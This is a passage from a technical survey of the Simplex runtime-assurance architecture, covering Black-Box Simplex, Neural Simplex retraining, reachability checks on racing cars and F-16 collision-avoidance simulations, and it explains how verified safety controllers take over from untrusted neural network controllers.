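A neural network can serve as the complex controller because Simplex works without any assumptions about that controller. Training sets thousands or millions of weights, and nobody can tell from reading them what the network will do in every case. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, report that methods for proving properties of networks still cannot handle the large ones in modern autonomous vehicles. Retraining also changes the weights, so an existing proof would no longer apply. The decision module avoids both problems because it needs only the network's command and a model of the plant.

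### Racing cars with learned drivers

Musau, Hamilton and colleagues at Vanderbilt University applied Bak's real-time reachability algorithm to learned controllers in *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*. They extended the algorithm to handle walls and obstacles and ran it on a one-tenth-scale racing car. Twenty times a second, the decision module calculates everywhere the car could go in the next second if the current command stayed the same. If any of those positions touches a wall or a traffic cone, a safety controller takes over and steers for the widest gap.

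This check is weaker than the one Bak and colleagues used for their pendulum. It shows that the car will not hit anything for the next second, but not that the safety controller could still prevent a crash after that. Nobody had verified the safety controller either. The car collided in 93 of 1,440 simulated runs with four learned controllers. More than half of those collisions happened at the highest speed, 1.5 metres per second, and the team eliminated them by checking further ahead.

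The real car completed 80 runs without a collision on a track that had no obstacles and was mostly less than a metre wide. The learned controllers drove the car for only 9 to 26 per cent of the time, depending on the settings, so the runs are mainly evidence that the safety controller can drive round a small track.

The same group then added moving opponents in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*. In one set of simulated races at 1.5 metres per second, a vision network collided in every run without Simplex. With Simplex, it still collided in 80 per cent of the runs with obstacles and 60 per cent of those without. In one traffic setting, a conventional controller driving at 0.5 metres per second never collided without Simplex but collided in all ten runs with it. The safety controller never exceeded 0.3 metres per second and stopped near obstacles, which may be dangerous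 when other cars are moving faster. Each percentage comes from only five runs, but the results support Musau and colleagues' view that ruling out collisions requires verifying the safety controller as well as the decision module.

### Returning control to a retrained network

In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), Phan, Grosu and colleagues kept the verified safety controller and worked on what happens after it takes over. The paper builds on Sha's design. Bak was not involved, but Scott Smolka and Scott Stoller, who co-wrote it, later worked with him. Some early Simplex systems disabled the complex controller until a person re-enabled it. Returning control automatically, as Crenshaw's design does, risks repeated takeovers, because a network that made a mistake in one state may well make it again in the same state.

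Phan and colleagues therefore set a stricter test for returning control. Their simulated rover has a top speed of 0.8 metres per second and needs 0.2 metres to stop from that speed. At top speed, it must stay at least 0.41 metres from any obstacle, which covers the stopping distance, a required clearance of 0.2 metres and a small allowance for gaps between its sensors. The safety controller takes over if the network's next command would break this rule. The network regains control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, which rules out another takeover for the next four time steps. For other plants, the decision module simulates the network's future commands and returns control if none of them would trigger a takeover soon.

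The network is also retrained on its mistakes. While the safety controller is in charge, the network keeps outputting commands that never reach the plant, and a simulation computes what each would have done. Reinforcement learning, which trains a controller through rewards and penalties, then adjusts the network. The rover's network loses 20,000 points for an unrecoverable command and gains 10,000 for reaching the target.

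After about 71,000 updates, the team tested the rover's network without Simplex from 1,000 starting points. The number of runs with an unrecoverable command fell from 100 to 8, and the number that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, which made the task easier. In a simulated artificial pancreas, the safety controller turns off the insulin pump, because nothing can remove insulin the patient has already received. A deliberately under-trained network reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none afterwards.

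A separate pendulum experiment showed that the penalties mattered. The team trained some networks without them, replacing each unrecoverable command during training with a safe one and training on the replacement. These networks issued an unrecoverable command in every test run, presumably because they had never learned what to avoid. Networks that received penalties for such commands issued none. Still, retraining only makes takeovers less frequent and does not prove a network safe.

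### Checking a plan instead of verifying a controller

A verified safety controller is hard to build for a plant with nonlinear equations, and a neural network might do the job better than any controller engineers can verify. Bak and four colleagues at Stony Brook removed the requirement that the safety controller be verified. Their design, described in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021), checks each plan the safety controller produces, so nobody has to prove in advance that all its plans will be good.

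A plan is a finite list of commands. It is permanently safe from a given state if, under every disturbance the model allows, the plant meets all its safety requirements at every step while it carries out the commands in order and then repeats the last one forever. For example, a car's plan might end with the car parked at the roadside, and an aircraft's plan might end with the aircraft flying in a circle that no other aircraft crosses.

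The decision module always stores one permanently safe plan. Each cycle runs as follows:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The safety controller produces a plan that begins with that command and continues with its own.
3. The decision module checks the new plan. If the plan is permanently safe, it replaces the stored one. If the plan fails or the check takes too long, the module keeps the stored plan.
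4. The module sends the first command of the stored plan to the plant and removes it from the list, unless it is the only one left.

Suppose a car is heading toward a wall, and its stored plan is to brake until it stops. When the complex controller commands acceleration, the safety controller generates a plan to accelerate for one step and then brake. If a check shows that the car would still stop before the wall, the car accelerates for that step, and braking remains the stored plan. When the car is too close to accelerate for another step, the check fails and the car brakes as already planned.

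The proof of safety is by induction. The stored plan is permanently safe at the start of the first cycle because the designers supply a safe starting plan. If the stored plan is permanently safe at the start of any cycle, it is still permanently safe when the module sends the plan's first command, because only another permanently safe plan can replace it. The plant then moves to a safe state from which the rest of the plan is permanently safe, so the stored plan is also permanently safe at the start of the next cycle. The proof doesn't depend on where the plans come from, so the system stays safe even if both controllers are wrong.

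Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the complex controller stays in charge throughout if three conditions hold:

- each of its commands leads to a state from which a permanently safe plan exists;
- the safety controller always finds a permanently safe plan beginning with that command if there is one;
- the decision module accepts every permanently safe plan.

An unverified safety controller is not guaranteed to meet the second condition, so engineers have to run tests to find out how often the complex controller loses control.

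### Robots and F-16s in simulation

In the first test, simulated robots crossed a circle to reach the opposite side. Both controllers planned about three seconds ahead by solving an optimisation problem, and the team stopped the solver early to make some of the plans unsafe. With 12 robots, the decision module rejected 10 proposed plans and used the stored plan instead. All the robots reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, just above the minimum safe distance of 1.7.

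However, the rule for the end of a robot plan only requires that the robots' straight-line paths do not cross after the last command. Two robots driving towards each other on parallel lines half a unit apart would satisfy this rule but still pass much too close. The decision module would also need to calculate their closest approach.

The second test used a detailed F-16 simulation with 16 variables per aircraft. The aircraft started around a circle, and the complex controller sent each one straight across, so they would collide in the middle. The safety controller used neural networks based on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The original system was a lookup table of hundreds of gigabytes, and engineers had compressed a reduced version of it into the networks.

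Researchers had proved what advice these networks give for certain inputs, but Mehmood and colleagues point out that such proofs do not imply that aircraft will avoid each other in flight. An F-16 has to roll before it can turn, so it follows the advice only after a delay, which changes the network's next input. The team had also adapted a system designed for two aircraft to work with many.

With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them pass 175 feet apart, and anything under 500 feet counts as a near mid-air collision. Black-Box Simplex, set to a minimum separation of 1,500 feet, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With four aircraft, both versions were safe, but the aircraft made much larger detours under the networks alone, staying 5,342 feet apart compared with 1,600 feet under Black-Box Simplex. With 15 aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision, while Black-Box Simplex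 kept every pair at least 1,500.5 feet apart, with the aircraft flying in a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

The spare half-foot in the last case is too small to serve as a margin for error, because two of these aircraft meeting head-on would cover that distance in about a third of a millisecond. The decision module intervenes only as much as the limit requires, so engineers have to include any margin in the limit.

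### What the check requires

The decision module has two seconds to check each aircraft plan. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time per aircraft, so in two seconds one processor could simulate 110 seconds of flight for a single aircraft, or just over 7 seconds for each of 15. Seven seconds is too short, because a right-angle turn takes 30 seconds at the networks' strongest advised rate of 3 degrees per second, and a plan must continue until every pair of aircraft has been moving apart for several seconds. With one processor per aircraft, the module could check 110 seconds ahead, about the time an aircraft needs to cross the circle. Even this estimate is optimistic, because the safety controller also has to simulate the flight to make its plan. If the checks took too long, the aircraft would be safe but could only follow their stored plan, which at the start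 is to fly in circles.

The guarantee also depends on an accurate model and a known state. In the F-16 test, the decision module checked plans on the same model that simulated the flight, so its predictions had no model error. For seven robots, the team allowed for sensor errors or small disturbances by calculating sets of possible states, which took about 2 milliseconds or less. The robots' equations are linear, and Mehmood and colleagues say the same calculation is currently intractable for large nonlinear systems. A group of 15 aircraft has 240 variables in total. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) add that a simulation checks only sampled moments, so strictly speaking a violation could occur between samples.

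Allowing for uncertainty reduces performance. In the racing-car simulations, the vision network controlled the car 80 per cent of the time when the decision module knew the car's parameters and position exactly. A 25 per cent uncertainty in the parameters reduced this to 56 per cent. With 45 per cent uncertainty and only an estimated position, the network controlled the car less than 2 per cent of the time.

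Some disturbances have no firm upper limit, so no controller can rule out an accident completely. Caccamo, who had worked with Bak on sandboxing, extended the idea to such cases. Zhong, Zamani and Caccamo (2021), in *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, let the designer choose ρ, the highest acceptable probability of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed period. The system accepts an unverified command only if

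(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ)(1 − r) ≥ 1 − ρ

where p₁ to pₖ are the risks taken in earlier steps, and r is the future risk if the plant carries out this command and the safety controller chooses all the later ones. If ρ is 1 per cent and the earlier steps used up 0.4 per cent, for instance, the system can accept a future risk of about 0.6 per cent.

The team tested this on a simulated room that had to stay between 19 and 21°C for six hours, with ρ at 1 per cent. The unverified controller always left the heater off and, by itself, failed in all one million runs. With the sandbox, 99.02 per cent of the runs stayed within the limits, and the system still accepted 19 per cent of the unverified commands. The method divides the state space into a grid, which took 2,000 cells for temperature alone, so it would be hard to apply to a plant with many variables.

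### Adjusting commands instead of switching

When the complex controller issues a dangerous command, Simplex replaces it completely, whereas a safety filter looks for the closest safe command. Suppose the earlier vehicle, which must stop before x = 100 metres, is at x = 45 and travelling at 20 metres per second. Half a second of full acceleration would make it overshoot by about 6 metres. Simplex would brake at full power, while a filter could allow an acceleration of about 2.3 metres per second squared.

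Hobbs and colleagues treat both methods as run-time assurance and say that filters make smaller, smoother corrections. But a filter must solve an optimisation problem in every cycle. Mehmood and colleagues object that the problem may have no solution or the solver may return a poor one, leaving the plant without a safe command. Black-Box Simplex would still have its stored plan to use.

Replacing an untrusted controller's commands has already worked in real F-16s, where the controller was a human pilot. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who lost consciousness in a hard turn in May 2016. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic ground-collision avoidance system then levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

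### Tests and designs from 2025 and 2026

Recent hardware tests have gone back to verified safety controllers. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), a small neural network balanced a rotating pendulum. The decision module used an ellipsoid of recoverable states, much as the early Simplex designers did. When someone pushed the pendulum hard, the network drove it towards instability, and the safety controller took over and steadied it. The network regained control only when the pendulum was close to upright.

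The researchers acknowledge that the guarantee for this pendulum is incomplete. The decision module should allow for one more bad command by predicting the next state, but they left out the prediction because computing time was short. The network's slowest response took 3.976 milliseconds of a 4-millisecond cycle. They relied instead on the ellipsoid being much smaller than the true recoverable region, and no command took the pendulum out of that region in their experiments.

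They also tested a rover that used a camera and a laser scanner to drive along a corridor with obstacles. They defined its safety zones by distance from obstacles instead of calculating a recoverable region. They report that the backup controller handled the network's failures on both machines.

Simplex can also fail if the sensing software misses an obstacle, because the decision module then relies on incorrect information about the vehicle's surroundings. An earlier design, Perception Simplex, addressed this by running a conventional laser-based detector alongside the neural network. Engineers can prove that the detector finds any obstacle above a minimum height, which increases with distance, and can use this to calculate a safe maximum speed. If the network misses an obstacle that the detector finds, the vehicle stops.

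Bansal and colleagues, including Sha, propose a less abrupt response. When an action from the learned software fails the safety check, the safety layer sends back the limit that the action would break, and the software generates another action. If that action also fails, the safety layer uses its own. They prove that the chosen action always meets the safety requirements if the check never passes an unsafe action and the safety layer always has a safe action available.

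They also let the safety layer use the learned software's lane detection, although certification standards prohibit unverifiable information in that layer. They argue that the guarantee can still hold if lane detection and obstacle detection do not depend on each other's results, because an error in one then cannot spread to the other. A fault in a shared sensor could still cause errors in both at once.
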